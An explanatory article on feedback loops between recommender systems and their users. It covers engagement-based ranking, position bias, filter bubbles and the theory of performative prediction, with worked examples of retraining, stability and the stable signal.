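# Feedback loops between personalisation models and the people they predict

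## What is the loop, and how does one turn of it work?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each person by predicting how they will respond. Such systems assemble the feeds of TikTok and YouTube, arrange the products on a shop's front page and pick the next song on a streaming service. The predictions come from a personalisation model, which holds the system's current estimate of each person's interests. Engineers train this model on records of people's past behaviour, much of which was a response to what an earlier version of the model had shown them. This creates a feedback loop, which *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) describes as a potentially endless cycle in which people's choices determine the training data, the trained recommender influences their next choices, and those choices go into the next round of training.

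The cycle also occurs outside feeds and shops. *Social Physics* (2026) gives the examples of navigation systems, which change drivers' routes and therefore the congestion they meet, and generative assistants, which influence language and the production of knowledge. Performativity is the general term for a prediction's causal influence on what it predicts.

### From a profile to a new model

The social network X (2026) has published code for its "For You" feed, with a description of the steps. When someone opens the feed, the software fetches a profile: the accounts the person follows and a history of recent likes, replies, shares and other actions. It collects candidate posts, partly from followed accounts and partly by searching the whole site for posts that match the person's history. For each candidate a neural network then estimates the probability of fifteen different responses, from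 liking the post to blocking its author. A weighted sum turns these into one number,

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i),$$

where the weight $w_i$ is positive for a like or a repost and negative for a block, a mute or a report. After a correction that keeps one author from filling the page, the posts with the highest scores go to the top. X has released only part of its system, and Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, from a German media research institute, doubts that partial code will clear up the disputes over whose posts the site favours. For the order of operations it is enough.

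According to Arvind Narayanan's essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), other large platforms work in much the same way and differ mainly in the response they predict. YouTube ranks by expected watch time. A company may care more about whether a user will still be using the platform next year, but nobody can trace that back to a single post, whereas a click or a swipe arrives within seconds. People still decide how much weight each response gets. Facebook's 2018 formula gave a reshare thirty times the weight of a like. The company cut this to 1.5 times in 2020, after finding that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful content.

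A person's exposure is the part of the available content that they see. It can be a small share even of what they asked for. Instagram, for example, reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

The response to that exposure is usually implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that engineers treat as a sign of preference, such as clicks, watch time and purchases. Ratings and surveys are more direct, but there are far fewer of them. YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed watches because that record was orders of magnitude larger. Engineers still have to decide which behaviour counts as positive. In the short-video feed that *RECAP* (2026) describes, a view is positive if it lasts more than seven seconds or reaches the end of the video, and a video shown without such a view is a negative. A video that was never shown is recorded as neither.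 Narayanan also objects that swiping is quick and automatic. A person may linger on an angry video and regret it an hour later, but the log records only the lingering.

The loop closes when engineers retrain the model on the new records and put the new version into use. *CS3* (2026) describes a common industrial arrangement. After an item appears on someone's screen, the system allows time for a response. The log entry then becomes a training example, and the system periodically copies the updated parameters to the live service. *Inherit4Rec* (2026) reports about 50 billion such examples a day on a single page of one short-video platform.

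The time between turns has become short. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built its *Monolith* (2022) system to overcome a limitation of general-purpose software, which kept training and serving completely separate. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) gives a median time of 45 minutes from a listener's action on the streaming service Yandex Music to an updated live model, with new parameters sent out every ten minutes.

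In the Yandex system, old recommendations also influence new ones in a less obvious way. The model represents each track by a short code, and tracks it treats as similar have codes that begin the same way. The engineers taught it which tracks are similar using the audio, records of tracks that people listen to together, and 220 to 240 million pairs of tracks that the production recommender had served in the same response. No listener had to like either track in such a pair, so the recommender's pairings shape the next model without anyone having judged them.

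Most of these systems draw on a catalogue produced outside the system. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes a system that generates personalised videos itself, guided by a model trained continuously on impressions, clicks, watch time and conversions. Responses to those videos then join the same stream of training data.

### What a "model of the public" consists of

Each of these platforms has a very large number of individual estimates that draw on one another, rather than a single picture of public taste. Narayanan summarises the method as guessing how a person will respond to a post from how similar people responded to similar posts. Users count as similar mainly because they responded to similar posts, and posts count as similar mainly because similar users responded to them.

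Collaborative filtering, which Amazon deployed in the late 1990s, recommends items to a customer that others with overlapping purchases have bought. Matrix factorisation became prominent through a million-dollar contest that Netflix opened in 2006. It takes a huge, mostly empty table of users against items and finds a short list of numbers for each user and each item. Combining a user's list with an item's list roughly reproduces the known entries and fills in the missing ones. Many current systems represent users and items as points in a space of hundreds of dimensions, where a user and an item that are close together are a likely match.

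Pooling many people's records lets the model make predictions for someone with little history, but it also spreads mistakes from one person's predictions to another's. If a thousand people click an item because it happened to be at the top of the page, the model raises its estimate of the chance that other people with similar records will click it, including those who have never seen it.

The estimates are weak for any one person. According to Narayanan's figures from 2023, people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts that most platforms recommend to them, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. He argues that these systems are powerful in aggregate, where they are good at finding posts that very many people will like and at matching niche posts to the few people receptive to them.

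### Two equally appealing videos

Suppose a page shows two videos, A and B, that visitors find equally appealing. Whichever video is listed first gets a click from 10% of visitors, and the other gets a click from 4%. On the first day, the page has no click data and puts A first at random. A thousand visitors give A 100 clicks and B 40. A model fitted to raw clicks now rates A 2.5 times as good as B and keeps it first, so the next thousand visitors again give A 100 clicks and B 40.

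This model is excellent by the usual standard, because its predictions of 10% and 4% were both correct. If B had happened to come first, a model with the opposite ranking would have been just as accurate. The mistake can't be detected from the log, because no visitor in it saw B on top.

B can stay in second place even if it is more appealing than A. Suppose B is twice as appealing, which doubles its click rate in either position. Its click rate in second place is then 8%, still below A's 10%, so it stays there. B would have to be more than 2.5 times as appealing as A for a ranking by raw clicks to move it up.

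Platforms can counter this loop through exploration, which means deliberately showing items the model does not rank highest in order to learn about them. In the earlier example of two equally appealing videos, suppose each gets the top position for 500 visitors. Each then collects 50 clicks from the top position and 20 from the lower one, and the equal totals of 70 reveal the tie. Swapping the order loses no clicks in this case, since the total is 140 either way. When one video is better, exploration means giving some visitors the worse ordering, and platforms differ in how much they explore. Narayanan singles out TikTok for its emphasis on exploration.

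Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, measured how an article's position in a list affected clicks on two live services, the digital library Sowiport and the reference manager JabRef. Over five months the services delivered ten million article recommendations in lists of six, about half of them in random order. If position made no difference, every place in a shuffled list would have the same click rate. On Sowiport the top place had a click rate of 0.189%, 53% above the expected 0.123%. On JabRef its click rate was 1.276%, 87% above the expected 0.683%.

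Readers also responded to relevance. When a position held the article the algorithm scored as most relevant, it drew about 29% more clicks than that position's average. Articles picked at random from the whole collection drew almost no clicks. A click is therefore evidence of both relevance and position, and an ordinary log does not separate the two.

An operator who knows the size of the position effect can divide it out, but a wrong estimate introduces a new error. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes a marketplace where customers look for professionals. The marketplace's staff had estimated the effect from ordinary, unshuffled logs. When they randomised part of the ranking, they found that the effect was large but much smaller than they had estimated. They had therefore been overvaluing professionals low on the page and undervaluing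 those near the top, the reverse of the mistake in the two-video example.

Offline evaluation, which tests a model on records of past behaviour without letting it influence anyone, tends to miss all this. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, state the problem formally. The error that matters is an average over all users $U$ and all items $I$,

$$L(f)=\frac{1}{|U|\,|I|}\sum_{u\in U,\; i\in I}\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(f(u,i),\,r_{ui})\big],$$

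where $f(u,i)$ is the predicted response of user $u$ to item $i$, $r_{ui}$ is the true response and $\delta$ measures the distance between them. The error that anyone can compute is an average over the set $D$ of pairs on record, with the observed response $r^{o}_{ui}$ in place of the true one:

$$\hat{L}(f)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,i)\in D}\delta(f(u,i),\,r^{o}_{ui}).$$

A model's error on logged records is a fair estimate of its error on the cases one wants to know about if both follow the same distribution. In a recommender they do not, because the system's earlier choices and the users' own selections determined which user-item pairs entered the log. Collecting more data in the same way does not remove this difference. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that the new feedback often goes into the test set as well as the training set, which gives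 both the same bias.

### What the loop can change

In the two-video example, the visitors' tastes never changed, and the loop distorted only the data. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* calls this an ML model feedback loop, in which a system retrains or tests itself on cases it has already sorted. Over many turns, the loop typically produces a rich-get-richer pattern, in which items with early exposure collect clicks that bring them more exposure.

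The loop may also change tastes. A listener who hears a lot of jazz because a model guessed "jazz" may come to like it, making the guess true even though it wasn't when the model made it. This kind of change, where what the system shows a person alters what they want, is called preference drift. It can be hard to tell from a distorted estimate of a fixed taste using the log alone, since jazz plays rise in both cases. The difference matters for the remedy because better statistics can correct a distorted estimate, but reweighting old clicks cannot recover a taste that has since changed.

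The loop also affects what people say and believe in public, as one person's response becomes another person's content. Narayanan cites research in which American politicians became less civil online because uncivil posts drew more attention. Those posts can then appear in everybody else's ranked feed, so the loop runs through a population instead of a single profile.

To keep claims about these loops testable, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, ask researchers to measure what people engage with, what the system shows them and what they think, and how each affects the next. The algorithm determines only how engagement affects exposure. Human psychology and the rest of society determine how exposure affects thought and how thought affects engagement. A study showing that a feed has become narrow has therefore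 tested the link from engagement to exposure, but not whether the narrow feed changed what anyone thinks.

### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

The worry predates the technology. Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, popularised the idea of the "Daily Me", a newspaper made for one reader. In his 1995 book *Being Digital*, excerpted in Elon University's collection of predictions, he imagined a software agent that would read every newswire, catch every broadcast and print a summary "in an edition of one". He did not expect people to want this all the time. In another extract in the same collection, he contrasts it with "The Daily Us", the paper people read for the crossword and the bargains in the advertisements, and imagines a knob for turning personalisation up or down.

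The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the Daily Me as a warning in his 2001 book *Republic.com*, which popularised the term "echo chamber" for the internet. His essay *Democracy and the Internet* (2001) begins by granting that people can learn far more than before, and faster. But he feared that people with almost unlimited choice would filter out competing views, according to *Loyal to 'The Daily Me'* (2007), a Times Higher Education review of the book's second edition. In this account, readers do the selecting, so no predictive model is needed.

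Eli Pariser, an internet activist, focused on the algorithm in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). His best-known example, which he retold in an interview for WNYC Studios, is of two people who searched for "BP" during the oil spill. One got news of the spill and its environmental consequences, and the other got investment advice. Pariser called the mechanism a "you loop" and wrote that it could behave like reverb from an amplifier. In a passage that Ben East Books' *Blogging in the Filter Bubble* (2020) quotes, he explained that a click signals an interest and so brings more articles on the same topic.

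But he described the dangers of filter bubbles more fully than how they arise. *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026) finds that later researchers filled this gap in different ways. Of the 40 empirical studies it analysed, some looked for the bubble in what the system recommends, some in what people consume and some in what people want. Contradictory findings about, say, political isolation are therefore less surprising, since the studies were often measuring different things.

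Defining two terms prevents much of this confusion. A filter bubble is a narrowing of what the system shows a person. An echo chamber is a strengthening of a person's existing interest or opinion through repeated exposure to it. Usage varies, and Albert and colleagues also require that people's own selections primarily drive an echo chamber. A record of the feed can establish a filter bubble, but establishing an echo chamber requires some measurement of the person. Either can exist without the other. A feed can shrink to cooking videos while the viewer's interest in cooking stays the same, and a man who reads the same partisan newspaper every morning can grow more certain of his views without using a recommender system.

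## Can a prediction that changes its own outcome still be right?

In the two-video example, the forecast that A would get more clicks than B came true because the page acted on it. Economists were arguing about such forecasts long before recommender systems existed. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell his reasoning in *Performative Prediction*. A forecast with enough authority and reach changes what people do, and so changes the outcome it was meant to predict. Morgenstern thought this distinguished forecasts of social events from forecasts of natural ones.

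A prediction can help make itself true or false, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example of each. When a hospital's model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, staff may follow up and the patient may stay well, so the prediction is self-negating. When a model gives a patient a high chance of dying, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. The hospital's records are misleading in both cases, because the useful warning counts as a mistake and the fatal prediction counts as a success. Recommendations tend to be self-fulfilling, while predictions of a clear road tend to be self-negating because drivers switch to that road.

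### A forecast that survives its own publication

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered Morgenstern mathematically. They distinguished private predictions, which influence nobody, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. Herbert Simon published a similar argument the same year about election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or loser (an underdog effect).

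Let the outcome $y$ be a number between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote, and let $p$ be the published prediction. A response function $R$ gives the outcome that follows each possible prediction, so $y = R(p)$. The prediction is right if $p = R(p)$. The theorem is that at least one such prediction exists whenever $R$ is continuous, meaning it has no jumps.

The proof uses the difference $R(p) - p$ between the outcome a prediction causes and the prediction itself. At $p = 0$ this difference is zero or positive, because the outcome cannot be below 0. At $p = 1$ it is zero or negative, because the outcome cannot be above 1. If $R$ is continuous, then by the intermediate value theorem the difference must equal zero for some $p$ from 0 to 1. At that point the prediction equals the outcome it causes.

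For example, suppose an underdog effect gives a candidate a vote share of $R(p) = 0.7 - 0.4p$, where $p$ is the share a pollster publicly forecasts. If the pollster publishes 70%, the candidate gets 42%. If the pollster corrects the forecast to 42%, the candidate gets 53.2%. But if the pollster publishes 50%, the candidate gets 50%.

This establishes that a correct forecast exists, but a pollster who doesn't know $R$ has no way to find it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, later studied markets under uncertainty and concluded that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. Looking back on the debate, Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, claimed only that a correct prediction exists in most self-defeating cases.

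Continuity also fails in ordinary situations. School counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success is below a fixed cutoff. A tiny change in the prediction can move a student across that cutoff and make a large difference to the outcome.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that accurate prediction is possible even when predictions change outcomes, if the forecaster can randomise. Accuracy here means calibration, so the event should happen to 30% of the people who receive a prediction of 30%. The forecaster can also require calibration within each of many groups. The result holds however outcomes respond to predictions, as long as outcomes stay within a bounded range and depend only on the person's characteristics and the prediction that person receives.

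The method needs no knowledge of the response function. Over many rounds, an algorithm makes predictions, records the outcomes and adjusts. One version chooses each new prediction so that past errors, weighted by how similar those cases are to the new one, cancel out. The finished forecaster then picks one of the rules from those rounds at random for each new case. Its calibration error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of rounds, the same rate as in ordinary statistics without feedback.

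Perdomo then gives an example in which such a forecast is accurate but worthless. An event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it if the forecast is higher, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and just over 50% is right on average, and passes every continuous statistical test to any desired precision. But the event then happens about half the time, and the forecast doesn't help predict when. Its average squared error is about 0.25, no better than guessing a coin toss. Always forecasting 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time, with an average squared error of 0.01. The random forecast matches its outcome, as Morgenstern's critics had asked, but has the largest error of any forecast available.

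### Stable models and optimal models

A recommender makes millions of individual predictions from one set of parameters, and each new set changes the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the field, extended the question from single forecasts to such models.

Write $\theta$ for a model's parameters. Ordinary machine learning assumes one fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replaced it with a distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\cdot)$, a function that gives, for each model that might be deployed, the data that would result from deploying it. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss, or error, of model $\theta$ on a data point $z$, then the average error of $\theta$ on a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ is

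$$\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

A model can now be the best in two different senses. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces:

$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})).$$

It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error after deployment of all the models that could be deployed:

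$$\theta_{PO} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta)).$$

The definition of stability compares models on the same data, while the definition of optimality evaluates each model on the data that results from its own use.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between a stable model and an optimal one with a biased coin. A model predicts a yes-or-no outcome for two groups, labelled $X=+1$ and $X=-1$. It predicts a probability of $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the model's influence on the outcome. With squared error, the stable model is $\theta_{PS} = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one is $\theta_{PO} = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

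When $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the stable model has $\theta = 0.25$. It predicts 75% for the first group, and the outcome occurs in 75% of cases. The optimal model has $\theta = 1/3$. It predicts 83.3% for the same group, but the outcome occurs in only 76.7% of cases. The stable model's probabilities are exactly right, yet the optimal model has the lower average error, 0.1833 against 0.1875. Its exaggerated predictions push the outcome probabilities further from 50%, which makes the outcomes easier to predict.

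Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these effects by splitting the error of a new model $\theta$ that replaces a current model $\phi$:

$$\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta)) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}.$$

The learning term is the new model's error on existing data. The steering term is the change in that error when deploying the model shifts the data. In the coin example, suppose an engineer considers replacing the stable model with the optimal one. On existing data, the optimal model has an error of 0.1944, worse than the stable model's 0.1875, so an engineer who judged it on that data would reject it. Deploying it, however, would shift the outcomes and lower its error by 0.0111, to 0.1833.

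Steering means lowering prediction error by changing people's behaviour rather than by learning more about it. For example, a platform might nudge people towards predictable habits. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "performative power" for how far a platform can push people in this way, which depends on its market position as well as its model. A performatively optimal recommender is optimal only by the chosen measure of error, so it may be bad for the people who use it.

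### Why the data never contradict a stable model

An engineer can check whether a model is stable using the logs alone. The engineer deploys the model, collects the responses and fits a new model to them. If the new model predicts those responses no better than the old one does, the old one is stable.

No such check exists for optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that stability is a property of a single model, whereas optimality depends on how that model compares with every other model, each evaluated on the data it would have produced. Nobody has those data without deploying the other models or knowing the distribution map in some other way.

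This is why a stable model can be poor without anyone noticing. In the two-video example, a model is stable whether it ranks A or B first. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call echo chambers an apt metaphor for this, but they are referring to the people who run the model, who never see data that contradict it, rather than to readers whose opinions harden.

Stability puts no general limit on how poor a model can be. Perdomo's forecaster, whose predictions stay near 50%, is stable because no alternative fits the data that follows its deployment better by more than a negligible amount. Yet its error after deployment is nearly the highest of any possible forecaster. A team that retrains until the model stops changing therefore knows that the loop has settled, but needs other evidence to judge whether the resulting model is good.

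### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when retraining reaches a stable model. They studied an idealised procedure in which the engineer deploys model $\theta_k$, collects all the data it produces and fits the next model to them exactly:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta_k)).$$

Three quantities decide the outcome.

- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models' parameters differ by a distance $r$, their data distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon r$. The measure of difference is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
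- The smoothness $\beta$ limits how strongly the data influence the fit. If a data point moves by a distance $r$, the slope of the loss at any given model changes by at most $\beta r$.
- The strong convexity $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. At a distance $r$ from the best-fitting model, the slope of the average loss is at least $\gamma r$.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and

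$$\|\theta_k-\theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k}\|\theta_0-\theta_{PS}\|.$$

If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma = 0.5$, for example, each retraining at least halves the distance to the stable model, so less than a thousandth of the original distance remains after ten rounds.

The proof compares two possible current models, $\theta$ and $\phi$, and shows that retraining brings them closer together. Let $G(\theta)$ and $G(\phi)$ be the models that retraining would produce from each. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta-\phi\|$. Now consider the slope of the loss at $G(\phi)$. On the data from $\phi$ the slope there is zero, since $G(\phi)$ is the best fit to those data (leaving aside minima on the edge of the allowed range). On the data from $\theta$, the slope at the same point can be at most $\beta$ times the difference in the data, or $\beta\varepsilon\|\theta-\phi\|$.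 But $G(\theta)$ is the best fit to the data from $\theta$, so by strong convexity the slope must also be at least $\gamma\|G(\theta)-G(\phi)\|$. Combining the two bounds gives

$$\|G(\theta)-G(\phi)\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\phi\|.$$

When the factor is below 1, each retraining shrinks the distance between any two candidate models. This makes retraining a contraction, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeating it converges to a single fixed point. Roughly, the curvature of the loss brings successive models closer together while the shifting data move them apart, and a factor below 1 means that the curvature has the stronger effect.

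Under similar assumptions, the stable model is also fairly good. Every stable model lies within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one, where $L_z$ is the maximum rate at which the loss can change as a data point moves. Stable models are therefore close to optimal ones when people respond only weakly to the model (small $\varepsilon$).

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is missing. In one example, the engineer chooses a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 to predict an outcome, which is 0 if $\theta$ is at least ½ and 1 if $\theta$ is lower. A model of 1 produces the outcome 0, so the engineer changes it to 0, which produces the outcome 1. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. In another example, the data change smoothly with the model, and as weakly as one likes, but the loss is a straight line.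 Retraining then moves the model back and forth between the two ends of the allowed range.

The theorem makes assumptions that are too simple for a real platform. In its distribution map, the data depend only on the model currently deployed, so deploying the same model in January and in June must produce the same data. This excludes tastes that keep drifting with repeated exposure and opinions that build up as people influence one another. The theorem also assumes that the engineer sees the entire population in each round. With finite samples, the number of data points that Perdomo and colleagues need grows exponentially with the number of variables in each data point.

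Testing a model on a sample can also mislead when the sample responds to predictions differently from everybody else. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, imagine a navigation company that tests a new model on selected drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers behave as the model predicts and the wider population does the opposite. The team derived limits on how wrong the company could be, and these limits loosen as more people change their behaviour in response to the predictions. They found the same trade-off in German employment records, where a model's risk scores decide who gets job training. The more people the employment service sends to training because of their scores, the less reliably it can learn from the results.

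### Beyond the threshold

Simple retraining can fail when people respond more strongly than the theorem allows. For several years, it was unclear whether a more sophisticated procedure could still find a stable model in such cases.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a performatively stable point is PPAD-complete even when the ratio $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is only slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have solutions but for which there is no known fast general method. Finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, is also PPAD-complete, so a fast algorithm for either problem would give one for every problem in the class. The result holds even for squared error and data that shift linearly with the model's parameters. The paper also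 proves, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that a procedure which learns about the loop only by retraining needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case. Particular problems may still be easy, and efficient methods exist if the ratio exceeds 1 by a very small margin relative to the desired precision. Above that margin, no retraining schedule will work efficiently for every problem.

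Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the obstacle by letting the engineer deploy a mixture of models, choosing one at random each time. The mixture counts as stable if no single alternative would have had a lower average error on the data the mixture produces.

Such mixtures come from no-regret algorithms, a standard family of online algorithms, which update their model after each new observation. An algorithm's regret after $T$ rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight, and the algorithm is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than $T$. Farina and Perdomo prove, without any assumption about how people respond, that an equal mixture of the $T$ models from any such algorithm is stable to within $\text{Regret}_T/T$, which shrinks towards zero. Their proof treats the pooled data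 as a sample of what the mixture produces, because each round's data came from the model deployed in that round. Low regret means that no single model would have done much better on the pooled data, and the remaining sampling noise averages out.

The example that alternated between 1 and 0 shows the effect of a small change of this kind. Suppose the engineer fits each new model to all the outcomes so far instead of only the latest. The first model, 1, produces the outcome 0, so the second model is 0. That produces the outcome 1, and the average of the two outcomes gives a third model of ½. The models are then 1, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, approaching ½, which is also the performatively optimal value. The original models kept alternating because the engineer discarded the older outcomes each time.

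Farina and Perdomo take their theorem to explain why common training methods do not usually cause runaway loops. The explanation is incomplete for large recommenders, because the theorem relies on regret guarantees that require a convex loss, one with a single valley, and a neural network's loss has many. Their result also concerns only stability. The ½ in this example is optimal, but in general a stable mixture can be as poor as a stable model.

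### Watch time and the stable signal

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, July 2026) takes a different approach to strong feedback. It allows the model's influence on the outcome to be arbitrarily large, whereas earlier theory treated that influence as a disturbance that had to be small. But it assumes that part of the outcome, the stable signal, does not depend on the model at all. In Hardt's main example, the outcome is how long a visitor watches a video, and the stable signal is the contribution of the video's quality. The platform's prediction also affects watch time, because the platform places a video more prominently when it predicts a high watch time.

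Write $s$ for the stable signal, in minutes, and $b$ for the strength of the feedback, so that each extra minute of predicted watch time adds $b$ minutes of actual watch time:

$$\text{average watch time} = s + b \times \text{current prediction}.$$

The engineer retrains by minimising squared error plus a penalty of $d$ times the square of the prediction. Penalising large predictions or parameters is called regularisation, and engineers normally use it to prevent a model from fitting noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives the rule

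$$\text{next prediction} = \frac{s + b\times\text{current prediction}}{1+d}.$$

Without a penalty, and with $s=2$, $b=0.5$ and an initial prediction of 10 minutes, successive retrainings give 7, 5.5 and 4.75, approaching 4. The distance from 4 halves each time because each round passes on only half of the previous error, while the video's quality always contributes its full 2 minutes. At 4 the prediction is exactly right, since people do watch for 4 minutes on average. Two of those minutes come from the video's quality and two from its prominent position.

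With $b=1.2$, each round magnifies the previous prediction. Starting from 10, the predictions go to 14, 18.8 and 24.56, and keep growing. Real watch time can't grow like this for long, since it is limited by the length of the video and the viewer's day, but the predictions stop tracking quality well before that limit. A penalty of $d=1$ halves the result of each update, so the sequence runs 10, 7, 5.2, 4.12 and tends to 2.5.

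In general, the prediction settles at $s/(1+d-b)$ if $b$ lies between $-(1+d)$ and $1+d$. This agrees with the retraining theorem. In the watch-time model, the ratio $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ equals $|b|/(1+d)$, because $b$ is the sensitivity and the penalty adds to the curvature of the loss. Regularisation therefore dampens the feedback loop, an effect separate from its usual purpose of reducing overfitting.

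The brake distorts the predictions. When the model with $d=1$ predicts 2.5 minutes, people watch for $2 + 1.2\times 2.5 = 5$. If $b$ is the same for every video, all predictions are too low by the same factor and the ranking is unaffected, which is enough for a feed. A system that uses the number itself, for example to set the price of an advertisement, would have to correct it. Anagnostides and colleagues worry more generally that extra regularisation can remove the meaningful equilibria of the original problem, so that the engineer gets a stable solution to a different problem.

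### Recovering the feedback from two updates

Hardt shows that an engineer can measure $b$ from successive predictions. Subtracting one update from the next cancels $s$, so each change in the prediction is $b/(1+d)$ times the previous change. In the first example, where $d=0$, the prediction went from 10 to 7 to 5.5. The changes are −3 and −1.5, so $b$ is their ratio, 0.5, and the stable signal $s$ is $7 - 0.5\times10 = 2$. With the penalty of $d=1$, the prediction went from 10 to 7 to 5.2. The ratio of the changes is 0.6, and multiplying it by $1+d$ gives $b=1.2$. The engineer doesn't have to wait for the loop to settle, because the method works even while the predictions are diverging.

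This method works only if nothing else changes in the meantime. Suppose the video in the first example goes out of fashion and its stable signal drops from 2 to 1.5 between the two updates. The predictions are then 10, 7 and 5, and the ratio of the changes is 0.67 instead of 0.5. The engineer would estimate the stable signal at about 0.33 minutes, far below either true value. Hardt acknowledges that when the signal or the feedback varies over time, the ratio no longer isolates $b$ without further assumptions. This is a serious restriction for news and short videos, which can lose their audience within days.

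### Does quality win in the end?

Hardt concludes optimistically that repeated retraining will eventually settle on item quality, even if a click is 90% the result of display ranking and only 10% the result of quality. When only the order of the items matters, the engineer doesn't have to tune a penalty to achieve this, and can instead rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt measures the remaining error as an angle between the predictions and the stable signal, and proves that each round multiplies the tangent of half that angle by at most $b/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the strength of the signal and $b$ is the strength of the feedback. With nine parts feedback to one part signal, the factor is 0.9. A model that starts with no relation to quality, at 90 degrees, is within about 11 degrees of it after 22 rounds.

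Training on old data slows this correction. Hardt works out the effect for language models trained partly on text that earlier models generated, where text from people is the stable signal. Suppose people write one tenth of the new text in each round. If engineers train only on the latest mixture, the initial error halves about every seven rounds. If they keep all the text in a growing pool, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $t^{-0.1}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. But old data prevented an oscillation in Farina and Perdomo's example, so engineers deciding how much history to keep trade steadiness against speed of correction.

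Hardt's conclusion does not apply to the two-video page, where a video up to 2.5 times as appealing as its rival could stay in second place forever. In Hardt's model, a slightly higher prediction brings a video slightly more attention, so a mistaken lead shrinks a little each round. On the two-video page, the leader got the full advantage of the top position however narrow its lead, and nothing shrank that lead. Hardt's analysis extends to some curved responses, including clicks whose log-odds rise linearly with the prediction, but not to a winner-takes-all position. He also assumes that every kind of item keeps some chance of appearing. An item that nobody sees produces no data, so retraining cannot correct its score.

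The watch-time model has a further limit when videos differ in how much they gain from promotion. Hardt lets $b$ vary between videos, so each settles at its own $s/(1+d-b)$. With no penalty, a video with $s=2$ and $b=0.5$ settles at 4, as before. Another video has $s=1$ but a higher $b$ of 0.8, perhaps because its striking thumbnail works well at the top of a page, and it settles at $1/(1-0.8)=5$. The second video ends up ranked above the first, although people would watch it for half as long without promotion and both predictions are exactly right.

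The reversal can take a while to appear. If both predictions start at zero, the better video leads for the first seven retrainings and falls behind on the eighth, so a shorter trial would have been falsely reassuring.

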